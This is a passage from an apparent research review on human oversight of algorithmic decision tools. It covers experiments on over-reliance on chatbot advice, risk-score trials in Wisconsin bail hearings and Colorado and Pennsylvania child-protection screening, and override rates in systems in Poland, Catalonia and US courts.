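Shaw and Nave's chatbot was unreliable from the start, whereas most tools that agencies keep are right most of the time. The greater worry for an office is a tool that works well for a long time and then develops a fault, such as the broken connection to hospital records that stopped patients' payments in the hypothetical benefits office.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes Spatola's own experiments, in which people's reliance on AI grew more over time when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their own deliberation. When the system later began to give incorrect guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. Their reliance had been reasonable when they acquired it, but it continued after the system stopped being accurate.

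Spatola's account fits Bainbridge's argument that people supervise reliable machines badly, and it suggests that the form of the help matters as well as its accuracy. But the article gives no sample sizes or effects, so an agency can't use it to estimate how long a system must work well before people start missing its errors, or how many they then miss. Spatola recommends that agencies test whether users can detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, which testing new staff in their first week would not show.

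*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI system expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident system remained more confident after it was gone. Giving them feedback on their performance during the task reduced the effect but did not remove it. Staff may therefore remain overconfident after an agency switches off a faulty tool.

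### Paying people and telling them their mistakes

If people follow wrong advice because checking takes effort, rewarding accuracy should make them do so less often. Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested this with 450 people online. Half worked as before. The other half earned 20 cents and a chance of winning $20 for each correct answer, and learned immediately after every puzzle whether they had been right.

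| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after asking for it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected correct advice after asking for it | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People detected wrong advice twice as often, without rejecting more correct advice. This is unusual and encouraging, because people who had simply become more suspicious would have rejected more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

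People who received rewards and feedback still followed most of the wrong advice they asked for. They had also become much better at solving puzzles alone. Wrong advice lowered their success rate by about 19 percentage points compared with puzzles where they had no chatbot, and by about 12 points for people without rewards or feedback. The comparison is rough because each person had only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it suggests that much of the gain came from trying harder in general rather than from resisting bad advice in particular.

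The result would also differ in an office where the software is usually right. The next table applies the same rejection rates to 1,000 recommendations, assuming that either 50% or 5% of them are wrong.

| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Condition | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | No reward or feedback | 100 | 62 |
| 500 | Reward and feedback | 212 | 39 |
| 50 | No reward or feedback | 10 | 118 |
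| 50 | Reward and feedback | 21 | 74 |

The reviewers are useful in both conditions when 500 recommendations are wrong. When only 50 are wrong, they do more harm than good even after the improvement, because there are many more correct recommendations to reject by mistake. These figures are not forecasts, since real reviewers of a reliable tool would probably reject fewer recommendations, both correct and incorrect. But they show why a detection rate from an experiment with many wrong recommendations should not be applied to a working system.

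Shaw and Nave changed the payment and the feedback together, so their experiment can't separate their effects. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* provides evidence on the effect of money alone. Putting money at stake partly restored people's willingness to hold back an answer, which suggests that they could still judge but had stopped doing so.

Few public offices could pay caseworkers for each correct decision, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruiters shows the danger of paying for the wrong thing. Immediate feedback is even harder to provide, because an office often never learns the right answer.

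### Planted errors

Planted errors are more promising than they might seem, because the office knows the right answer and can give reviewers the immediate feedback that real cases don't provide. Shaw and Nave in effect planted errors in their chatbot's advice. Participants who received no feedback saw many of these errors and still followed most of the wrong advice they asked for. Exposure to errors is therefore unlikely to keep reviewers alert unless somebody tells them what they missed.

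That inference goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and no office could plant errors that often. Participants also solved only seven puzzles, in one sitting. The experiment therefore does not show that planting one file in twenty over several months would also double detection. The extra work is easier to estimate. If one file in twenty were planted, reviewers would spend about 5% of their time on files that lead to no decision, and the office would have to make sure that nobody lost a payment because of a test.

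### Judging first, pausing and explaining

It is easy to build a system in which reviewers record their own view before they see the software's. In one condition of *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), online workers estimated the risk for each of 50 defendants, then saw the algorithm's estimate and could change their own. In three other conditions, an assistant determined after each estimate whether to show any advice.

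Reconsidering took little time. The experiment lasted between 19.9 and 23.3 minutes across its five groups, a difference of at most about four seconds per defendant. But the profiles were short, and every group made its own estimate first. If a caseworker who would otherwise have glanced at a recommendation had to judge first, the extra time would mainly go to reading the file.

It is less clear whether judging first improves detection. In Green and Chen's experiment, 156 people described how they had used the score. The 58 who made their own judgement and then took the score into account earned an average reward of 0.79, as did the 79 who started from the score and adjusted it. The ten who followed the score earned 0.81, and the nine who ignored it earned 0.77. People chose these strategies themselves, and some may have described them inaccurately, so this is weak evidence. It gives no sign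 that judging first helps when the reviewer has no information that the software lacks.

The argument for having reviewers judge a case before they see the algorithm's recommendation is stronger when they have information of their own. For example, a caseworker who has phoned Nadia and written down "in hospital" before seeing the recommendation to "stop" can weigh that fact against it.

Forced pauses are a type of cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts people before they can accept advice and prompts them to think. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites, concluded that such designs can reduce over-reliance. A pause adds the same delay whether the recommendation is right or wrong, and 30 seconds on each of 400 files adds up to three hours and 20 minutes.

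Extra time alone may do little to stop people following wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, when people asked for an answer and it was wrong, those with no time limit followed it 74.6% of the time, and those with thirty seconds followed it 72.3% of the time. The group with no limit mostly did not use the extra time to check. To help, a pause probably has to include a task, such as naming one fact in the file that counts against the recommendation.

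Explanations are the easiest remedy for the software industry to supply. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its wrong answers, and the recruiters saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. Explanations did not prevent over-reliance in either experiment, but neither had a group without explanations, so they can't show that explanations are useless. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output.

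Many explanations fail that test. If software recommends "stop" and links to the record showing that Nadia returned her form late, a caseworker can check the date in seconds. If it instead lists the weights of a hundred factors, reading the file herself would be quicker for the caseworker, and accepting the recommendation would be quicker still. Even the link only helps her verify the date, and doesn't indicate that Nadia might have an excuse.

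### Why some studies find too much reliance and others too little

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers give people the chance to make different mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who asked the chatbot relied on it too much when it was wrong, following 79.8% of its wrong answers, and too little when it was right, rejecting 7.3% of its right ones. Researchers who give participants a lot of wrong advice will therefore mainly observe over-reliance. If the advice is better than most participants' own judgement, as in Green and Chen's work, the most damaging mistake will usually be departing from it.

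The kind of task also matters. Following wrong advice about the price of a pen looks careless because anyone can check the price, whereas nobody can yet check whether a defendant will come to court next month. Green and Chen's participants gave the score 61% of the weight, but on average they would have been more accurate if they had given it all the weight. People can therefore use a tool heavily and still rely on it too little, at least if accuracy is the only aim.

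Researchers also differ about what people's reliance on algorithms should be compared with. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people do not follow an algorithm more than a human expert, and Spatola found that human expertise still has more influence than algorithmic expertise. *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, however, cites work by Klingbeil and colleagues in which just knowing that advice came from AI could lead people to rely on it too much in risky decisions, even against their own interests. These results don't settle whether people defer more to software than to human advisers. The answer may not matter much to an agency, because a caseworker who defers to any confident adviser will still defer to the software.

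The same experiment can be summarised in ways that seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission website, reported that the recruiters and bankers had "largely ignored" the AI's advice, whereas EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow advice from a fair system as from an unfair one, and that oversight might perpetuate discrimination. Both summaries can be true. If people give a little weight to any advice, they follow fair and unfair software equally, and the unfair software still shifts their choices towards its recommendations. The 2024 summary might reassure an employer who fears rubber-stamping, but it gives no reassurance to an applicant whom the software marked down for being a woman.

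Serving judges seem more like the recruiters than the people solving puzzles. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override risk scores, and that the scores have so far had at most a modest effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A judge who departs from a score may have noticed something in the courtroom that no online participant could have seen, or may be counting convictions again that the score already includes.

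## Trials and natural experiments in courts and child protection

Judges and child-protection staff know things about a case that participants in an online experiment do not. To find out whether these officials use scores well, researchers have compared real cases in which an official could see a score with cases in which the official could not. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which cases come with a score. In a natural experiment, an outside event such as a software fault determines which cases do, and researchers have to argue that it selected them almost at random.

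### Outcomes that depend on the decision

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come to court. This is the selective-labels problem, in which researchers see outcomes only for the decisions that officials took. Green and Chen's laboratory experiment avoided it by using only defendants whom courts had released, but researchers who study a working judge can't choose their cases that way. The problem can also make a bad decision-maker look good. A judge who demanded bail from everyone would never wrongly release anybody without bail, and nobody could count the defendants who would have come to court anyway.

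In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show that a randomised trial can still measure how much a score changes the number of mistakes. In a hypothetical trial, a judge decides 1,000 cases without a score and 1,000 with one.

| Invented trial | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, came to court | 600 | 620 |
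| Released without bail, missed court | 150 | 130 |
| Required to pay bail | 250 | 250 |

Because defendants were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people, *K*, who would come to court if released without bail. The judge needlessly demanded bail from *K* − 600 people in the first group and *K* − 620 in the second, which is 20 fewer. In the second group, the judge also released 20 fewer people who then missed court. The score therefore prevented 40 mistakes, although the total number of mistakes is unknown because *K* is unknown. The calculation assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw a score, since that knowledge might change their behaviour directly.

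### One judge in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method on their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge decides whether the arrested person must deposit money with the court before release (cash bail) or can go free without a deposit (a signature bond). The Public Safety Assessment gives three separate scores for the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula combines the three scores with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends cash bail or a signature bond.

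*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that only one judge took part in the trial. The judge saw the assessment only when the case number was even. The table compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations, using interim data from the trial.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
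| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 69.9% of cases when the recommendations were hidden and 75.5% when they were shown. Showing the recommendations therefore raised agreement by less than six percentage points, and the judge still departed from them in about a quarter of cases. A county that knew only the 75.5% figure might wrongly conclude that its judge followed the tool in three out of four cases, because most of that agreement would have occurred without the tool.

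Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. But following the tool in every case would have produced significantly more mistakes than the judge made with or without it, for both missed court dates and new violent crimes. The extra mistakes would mainly have been requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble.

This second result must be inferred, because the tool never decided a case alone. When the recommendation was hidden, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended bail. Researchers know what those people did next, so they can check how often the stricter recommendation would have been right. The judge also required bail from 89 people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on one. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst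 results the tool could have achieved.

A rough calculation uses only these two groups. Even if the tool was right about all 89, it would have made more mistakes than the judge unless at least 53 of the 195 missed court. That threshold treats unnecessary bail and a missed court date as equally bad. If unnecessary bail were half as bad as a missed court date, the threshold would be 36. Whether the judge or the tool did better can therefore depend on a value judgement. It also depends on the county's formula, because a formula that recommended bail less often would have recommended it unnecessarily in fewer cases.

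Raji and Liu question the assumption that the judge treated each case separately. A judge who sees scores in only half the cases might start to ignore them to treat everyone consistently. In their models, judges may also become less responsive after many high-risk warnings, or after seeing the tool make mistakes. If so, a county that displayed the score in every case might get a different result from the trial. Their mathematical models and simulation with the trial's data show that such a bias is possible, but not that this judge had it. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted their analysis to first arrests to make the assumption of separate treatment more credible, though a judge's habits could still carry over from one defendant's first arrest to another's.

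### Child-protection teams in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills describe a trial they ran with many more decision-makers. In a large Colorado county, teams of about six social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families an investigator should visit. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers. It randomly assigned each household to have the tool's scores shown to the team or hidden, and the household kept that assignment if it was reported again. Workers did not have to consult the tool, but they recorded its scores in at least 73% of the cases where scores were available.

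The tool, like Allegheny's, gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. Given one child who later entered foster care and one who didn't, it would rate the first as higher risk about 76% of the time. Even children who scored 20 had only a 48% chance of being removed.

An agency's own files contain little about what happens to children whom nobody visits. Grimon and Mills therefore linked the children to hospital records from across the state. Hospital visits are an imperfect measure of abuse, but the records cover every child, whether or not an investigator came.

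The study's summary reports a 29% fall in child injuries. That figure seems to come from children referred in the first year, for whom researchers had longer hospital records. The researchers had not specified this subgroup in advance. Among all 4,681 children, admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

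The evidence is a little stronger for an index that combines injuries with five other types of hospital visit, such as those related to substance abuse. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a result with a 4.6% probability under the same assumption. The share of children with extremely high index values fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, although the researchers had not planned this comparison either. They found no clear change in removals or in new reports to the hotline, but the trial was too small to detect even fairly large effects on removals. The results are encouraging, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

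### How the teams used the scores

Teams that could see the scores chose different children to visit, but not by following the scores. They were no more likely to send an investigator to a high-scoring child, and the share of children visited stayed at about 30%. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had scores, compared with 6% when it did not. Children whom teams with scores decided not to visit also came to less harm afterwards, although this difference was only marginally significant. The investigators did not receive the scores, so the scores are unlikely to have made them look harder for injuries.

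Notes from the meetings point to a possible explanation. Teams with scores were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody arrangements, and about four points more likely to use words that distinguish a new concern from an old one, such as "prior", "new" and "immediate". The algorithm used a family's history but not the current allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that, because the score summarised that history, workers could spend less effort on searching for it and more on what the caller had just reported.

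The tool also helped most in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This fits the explanation, but counting words is an indirect way to measure attention. Seeing any number on the screen might have reminded workers to consider the family's past. The trial had no group that saw a meaningless score, so it can't rule this out.

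Teams chose not to investigate some of the highest-scoring children. Among those who scored 20, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the scores, but only 0.1 above when they could. The difference is only marginally significant, but it suggests that workers who could see the scores were better at recognising which high-scoring children did not need a visit. Their agreement rate would have shown almost no improvement, because they did not visit high-scoring children more often overall.

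This result also casts doubt on rules that require an investigation above a certain score. When workers did not have the tool, such a rule might have identified several children in danger. Once workers could see the scores, they seemed to find many of those children themselves, so the rule would have added many visits for little benefit.

### More intervention in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, which found a different pattern. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received either the usual case records alone or the records with a risk score.

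In Northampton, more of the children with the highest risk scores entered foster care or received services when workers had the score, while little changed for children with lower scores. Reports of further maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. In Colorado, by contrast, the tool seemed to help workers examine other information without steering them towards children with high scores.

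Reports are harder to interpret than hospital visits because they depend on someone noticing a problem and calling. Fewer reports could mean that children were safer, but they could also result from additional foster placements, even if some of those were unnecessary, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported. The fall in reports can be attributed to the score because of randomisation, but this does not show whether each removal was justified.

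Extra placements could also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Allegheny's model, for example, predicts whether a child will be removed from home. If a county with such a model removed more children because they had high scores, its records would show more high-scoring children in foster care, and the predictions would appear to have come true.

### When the displayed score was wrong

A trial that compares decisions made with and without a score doesn't directly test whether people can tell a good score from a bad one. Allegheny's hotline software provided a rare test of this in real cases when a fault made it show some incorrect scores, which researchers could later compare with the scores the model should have produced.

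De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. Staff were not simply ignoring the tool, since their decisions generally moved closer to its assessments after the county introduced it. They could still consult the family's records and the caller's account, which may have made some wrong scores look implausible.

This comparison uses the corrected score as its standard, so it partly avoids the selective-labels problem because nobody needs to know what would have happened to the children. However, a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. The study therefore shows that staff resisted errors caused by a software fault, but it does not show that they could identify every bad prediction.

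The test was also fairly mild. According to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, and the displayed score was generally close to the true one. Staff may be good at noticing a score that doesn't fit the file and still miss a persistent error that affects many similar families.

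### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

Another county in the western United States introduced a risk-scoring tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, screening teams could see the scores in their morning meetings but not in the afternoon. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this unplanned difference to study the tool. Its data contain about 130,000 observations of children in referrals from 2020 to 2023, although its main regressions use fewer than 7,000.

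They report that access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk referrals, and more likely to send the cases they accepted to a less intrusive type of assessment. They found no similar effect on high-risk referrals. The effects faded over time even though teams consulted the tool more often. A county that tracked only how often staff opened the tool could therefore think the tool's influence was growing.

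Mornings and afternoons are not as comparable as randomly assigned groups. After the launch, teams accepted 48% of referrals in the morning and 37% in the afternoon, although the average risk score was the same. The types of report also differed. One remedy would be to compare the gap between morning and afternoon before and after the launch. Haim and Vaithianathan present this as their method, but they later acknowledge that they could not do this because unreliable timestamps prevented them from separating the sessions in the earlier period. Their estimates may therefore reflect other differences between the sessions.

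They also conclude that a policy based on the scores would have performed better than the workers' decisions. They measured success by whether a child was removed from home within two years, which is what the algorithm was trained to predict. Removal usually follows an investigation, so the records can't show how many children would have been removed if a team had decided to visit them. The Colorado trial is more informative on this point because its hospital records did not depend on the agency's actions.

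Because the effects were small, Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring referrals by default and require teams to explain any decision not to. This might increase the score's influence on decisions, but the Colorado results give little reason to expect that it would protect many more children, at least where teams already use the scores with care.

### Unequal use of the same score

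Officials can also change who bears the burden of decisions by following scores more readily for some groups than for others. Researchers can study this without solving the selective-labels problem, because they can see every decision even when they can't see what would have happened otherwise. But a smaller gap between groups doesn't show that the decisions improved.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions about Black and white children in Allegheny before and after the county introduced its tool. The racial gap in the share of reports that led to an investigation shrank by 19%. The researchers also calculated scores for cases that predated the tool, so they could compare similar cases from both periods. Among children with the same score, the gap shrank by 2.7 percentage points, nearly half of its earlier size.

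Racial gaps also shrank in decisions made after the investigation. Among investigated families, the gap in opening a case fell by five to six percentage points, and the gap in removing a child within three months fell by three points. Investigators never saw the score, so the tool must have narrowed these gaps by changing which families they visited. A second method used a comparison group of serious abuse reports, which the law required the county to investigate with or without the tool. It gave similar results, although those records went back only to 2015.

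A smaller gap can mean fewer visits to Black families, more visits to white families or both. Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that their study does not show whether the changes made children better off. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who also studied Allegheny, found that introducing the tool had no effect on racial or socioeconomic disparities. The two groups analysed the data differently, and neither had a randomised comparison, so the reduction is not yet established.

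The Colorado trial randomised access to the scores, but only 170 of its children were Black. When teams could not see the scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than a non-Black child in that range. The difference almost disappeared when teams could see them. Some of the groups behind these figures contained as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain. Grimon and Mills also estimated that access to scores reduced differences in later harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income, but those reductions could be due to chance. An earlier version of their paper reported a highly significant result, which they later traced to a calculation error in the statistical software.

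Studies of judges are less encouraging. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that giving judges risk scores affected racial disparities in felony sentencing in Virginia. Albright found that Kentucky judges making pretrial decisions responded to risk scores differently depending on the defendant's race, which increased the racial gap in bonds that require no money. *Better Together?* describes the overrides in Albright's study as less lenient towards Black defendants.

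These findings resemble the laboratory results in which a high score had more influence when the defendant was Black. They also show why testing an algorithm alone for bias isn't enough. Even if two defendants with the same score presented the same risk, a judge could accept a lenient recommendation for one and reject it for the other, and an auditor who looked only at the scores would not detect the difference.

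Three of the child-protection studies have links to the people who design such tools. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool and, with Putnam-Hornstein, built Allegheny's under contract. Both co-wrote the study of racial disparities in Allegheny, and Vaithianathan also co-wrote the morning-and-afternoon study. Neither co-wrote the Colorado trial, but it was part of a research programme they led. The researchers disclosed these connections in the Allegheny and Colorado papers. The connections make independent replication more valuable, though they don't make the results wrong.

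### Whether people add value to the tool

In Dane County, the judge made better decisions with the tool than the tool would have made alone, but the tool did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. By contrast, most participants in Green and Chen's laboratory experiment would have been more accurate if they had copied the score. Both results can be true, because those participants were members of the public who saw only short profiles.

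The Colorado trial gives weaker support for the claim that people improve on an algorithm's decisions. State law prevented the researchers from letting the algorithm decide alone. For example, the law requires a visit when there is a clear allegation that a child has been sexually abused, even if the child has no previous record and may have a low score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had sent investigators to the 30% of children with the highest scores.

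To do this, they divided the children whose teams had no scores into four groups, according to whether the workers and the algorithm would each have chosen a visit:

- Where both made the same choice, the researchers used the harm that hospitals recorded.
- Where only the workers chose a visit, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without it.
- Where only the algorithm chose a visit, they tried a range of assumptions about how much harm the visit would have prevented.

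The second assumption favours the algorithm, because some children surely benefited from the visits that workers arranged. Even so, children did slightly better under workers with scores than under the algorithm alone, unless a visit prevented an implausibly large amount of harm. The difference was too small to rule out chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that scores helped workers than that workers improved on the scores.

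Workers' judgment had a clearer effect on which children investigators visited. The algorithm alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did when deciding without its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly found that disparities in Allegheny's actual decisions were much smaller than those the algorithm alone would have produced.

These results probably depend on what information the tools leave out. The Colorado algorithm did not use the current allegation, and workers knew this, so they had a clear reason to depart from the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that this deliberate division of information may have helped workers and the algorithm complement each other. The Colorado teams also reached decisions together, whereas in Allegheny one supervisor decides.

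All these tools are modest statistical models that produce scores or simple recommendations from recorded facts. A language model, by contrast, could read the hotline caller's account, summarise the family's history and draft a reason for closing the report. Workers would then have much less information that the software had not already interpreted, and the division of labour that seemed to help in Colorado might disappear.

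Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a large language model as a hypothetical replacement for the judge and found that its decisions would have been worse. They did not give its advice to the judge, so their test doesn't show how officials respond to fluent explanations. The result also dates from 2024, so it can't establish how well a current model would perform.

### Why better outcomes do not prove control

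Suppose two child-protection offices each receive 1,000 reports and fail to visit 60 children who later come to harm. Both then introduce the same tool. If staff always followed it, each office would fail to visit only 40 such children.

Suppose two child protection offices each miss 60 cases without an algorithmic tool and 40 with it. At the first office, supervisors approve every recommendation without reading the file. At the second, they study each case and overrule the tool when they have good reason to. Only the second office has meaningful human control over its decisions, but a randomised trial of access to the tool would show the same one-third reduction in missed cases at either office.

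The difference would become obvious if the tool developed a fault. The first office would keep approving its recommendations, while supervisors at the second might notice that they no longer matched the files. Researchers could not distinguish the two offices by their average outcomes in a trial held while the tool was working well. They would need to examine what staff did when the tool was wrong, as the researchers in Allegheny did.

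People can also have control without making better decisions. The Dane County judge had the authority to reject the recommendation and often did, but seeing it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. This judge would fail a test of control based on improvement, despite having kept a good deal of independence.

Better average results also don't help a family that the tool keeps flagging because of an error in its records, unless somebody can find and correct the error. In Colorado, workers knew what kinds of data the algorithm used but received no explanation of why a particular child's score was high, so they could explain their own decision to a parent but not the score that had informed it.

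The trials also vary only whether an official can see a score. They don't test the county's earlier choices about what the tool predicts, which records it uses and how the screen presents the result. In Dane County, the same formula turned scores into recommendations in every case. Comparing cases with and without the recommendation therefore can't show whether the judge would have chosen that formula, or even knew how much the risk tolerance built into it affected the recommendation.

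To test human control directly, researchers would have to vary the quality of the algorithm's advice and see whether officials' decisions changed for the right reasons. They can't ethically give false scores to officials deciding whether a child is in danger, so they would have to plant errors in closed cases or in test files that affect nobody.

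## Records of agreement and override in working systems

Most agencies keep a log of what the software recommended and what staff decided, and occasionally a researcher obtains those records or studies recordings of the meetings. The records come from real work, but few agencies deliberately vary the working conditions, for example by planting errors in files or hiding scores at random. This makes it harder than in an experiment to tell why staff followed the software or departed from it.

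### How often people depart from the software

Published override rates vary widely. Clerks at Polish job centres overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that bail judges in a large American city overrode 54% of recommendations to detain a defendant. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) measured how often managers passed over applicants who had done better in a job test. In Catalonia, prison staff use a protocol called RisCanvi to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* gives no figure but reports that the staff's evaluation seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases.

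| System | Rate | What it counts | Period | Still running? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling of the unemployed, Poland | Just under 1% overridden | Clerks' changes to a computed profile | Early figures after the 2014 launch | No; the government set abolition for December 2019 | AlgorithmWatch |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | "Great majority" agree | Staff evaluations that match the algorithm's | Eleven years after launch | Yes, after about 15 years of use | AlgorithmWatch |
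| Bail recommendations, mid-Atlantic US city | 18% overridden (12% of "release", 54% of "detain") | Defendants whose release or detention differed from the recommendation | October 2016 to March 2020 | The city suspended it in March 2020 | Angelova and colleagues |
| Hotline tool, Allegheny County | 61% agreement | Calls that the software marked for automatic screen-in | Published in 2019 | In use in 2024 under revised rules | The county's evaluation summary |
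| Hotline tool, Douglas County, Colorado | Two decisions changed to follow a score | 207 reports, only some of which came with a score | Soon after launch | The county has updated it since | Wildeman |
| Job test at 15 firms | 22% | Exceptions as a share of the most a manager could have made | Published in 2015, revised in 2017 | Unknown, because the firms are anonymous | Hoffman and colleagues |

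Ranking these systems by their rates would be a mistake because each row counts something different. Angelova and colleagues, for example, treat defendants as detained if they stay in jail because they can't pay bail. If a judge is advised to release a defendant and sets bail that she expects him to be able to pay, but he can't, the data record this as an override.

Agreement rates also depend on the mix of recommendations. The bail software recommended release in about 84% of cases. Judges agreed with it 82% of the time, but a judge who released everyone without reading the scores would have agreed with it about 84% of the time.

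The Polish and Catalan rows have the weakest evidence. Both rely on journalism by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decisions and is critical of such systems. It does not say which months or offices the Polish statistics cover, and "great majority" could mean 70% or 97%. The Polish account does fit what scholars have reported about the pressure on staff.

High agreement between staff and the tool in Catalonia would matter a good deal, because the tool is now used far beyond its original purpose. It was meant for prisoners such as murderers and sex offenders, but by 2022 it affected the cases of about 7,713 people, according to an audit by Eticas that Euronews (2024) describes. The Catalan justice department defended the tool's accuracy to the newspaper Ara, saying an external audit had found a "robust predictive capacity", and government sources put its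 success rate at 75% to 80%. Neither claim shows whether staff examine the tool's results.

Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the tool, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If experts judging alone would be stricter, but their official evaluations nearly always match the tool's, then the tool is probably moving some of them towards leniency. This is only a hypothesis, because the two observations may come from different years and versions of the tool. It also shows that deference to software need not harm the person it scores.

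### What makes staff follow or depart

Poland's tool divided unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30% fell into the third profile, which covered people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little in practice. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that the system deprived people of a right of appeal. The clerk's power to change a profile was therefore one of their few protections.

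AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each profile in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. Correcting a wrong profile made a clerk personally responsible for the decision, when she could have followed the procedure by accepting it.

Clerks could also influence a profile without overriding it, so an override rate below 1% doesn't prove that the computer decided the other 99% of cases. The software used 24 pieces of information, many of which came from an interview in which the clerk matched spoken answers to a fixed list. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. A clerk who expected the software to assign the wrong profile could choose a different option, and the log would show no override. AlgorithmWatch found that practice varied between offices. In many, the computer's profile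 was final. In others, it was one part of a wider assessment, and in some cases staff may have adjusted the decision to suit the unemployed person.

Officials with little time do not always follow recommendations. In the American city, bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually made their decision beforehand from a written report. They still overrode nearly a fifth of the recommendations. Unlike the Polish clerks, they could do so for any reason.

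In the same city, the officers who prepared the reports could recommend departing from the algorithm only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention, while nearly half of the judges' overrides were in favour of release. The comparison is loose because officers and judges have different jobs and the judges read the officers' recommendations. But it suggests that requiring a supervisor's approval may affect which way people depart from the software as well as how often.

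Fear of blame can also change within weeks. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they returned to their usual decisions. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra agreement did little for public safety. If a court reported its agreement rate for the election season, readers might mistake its judges' increased caution for discipline.

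A recommendation can also protect an official who wants to be lenient. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with their having made leniency less risky for judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

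### The judges who beat the algorithm

These rates don't show whether the overrides were good decisions. Angelova and colleagues tried to assess this for the bail judges, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges. In each case, the judge saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation to release or detain. Local law required judges to release most people while minimising these two outcomes, which the researchers call misconduct.

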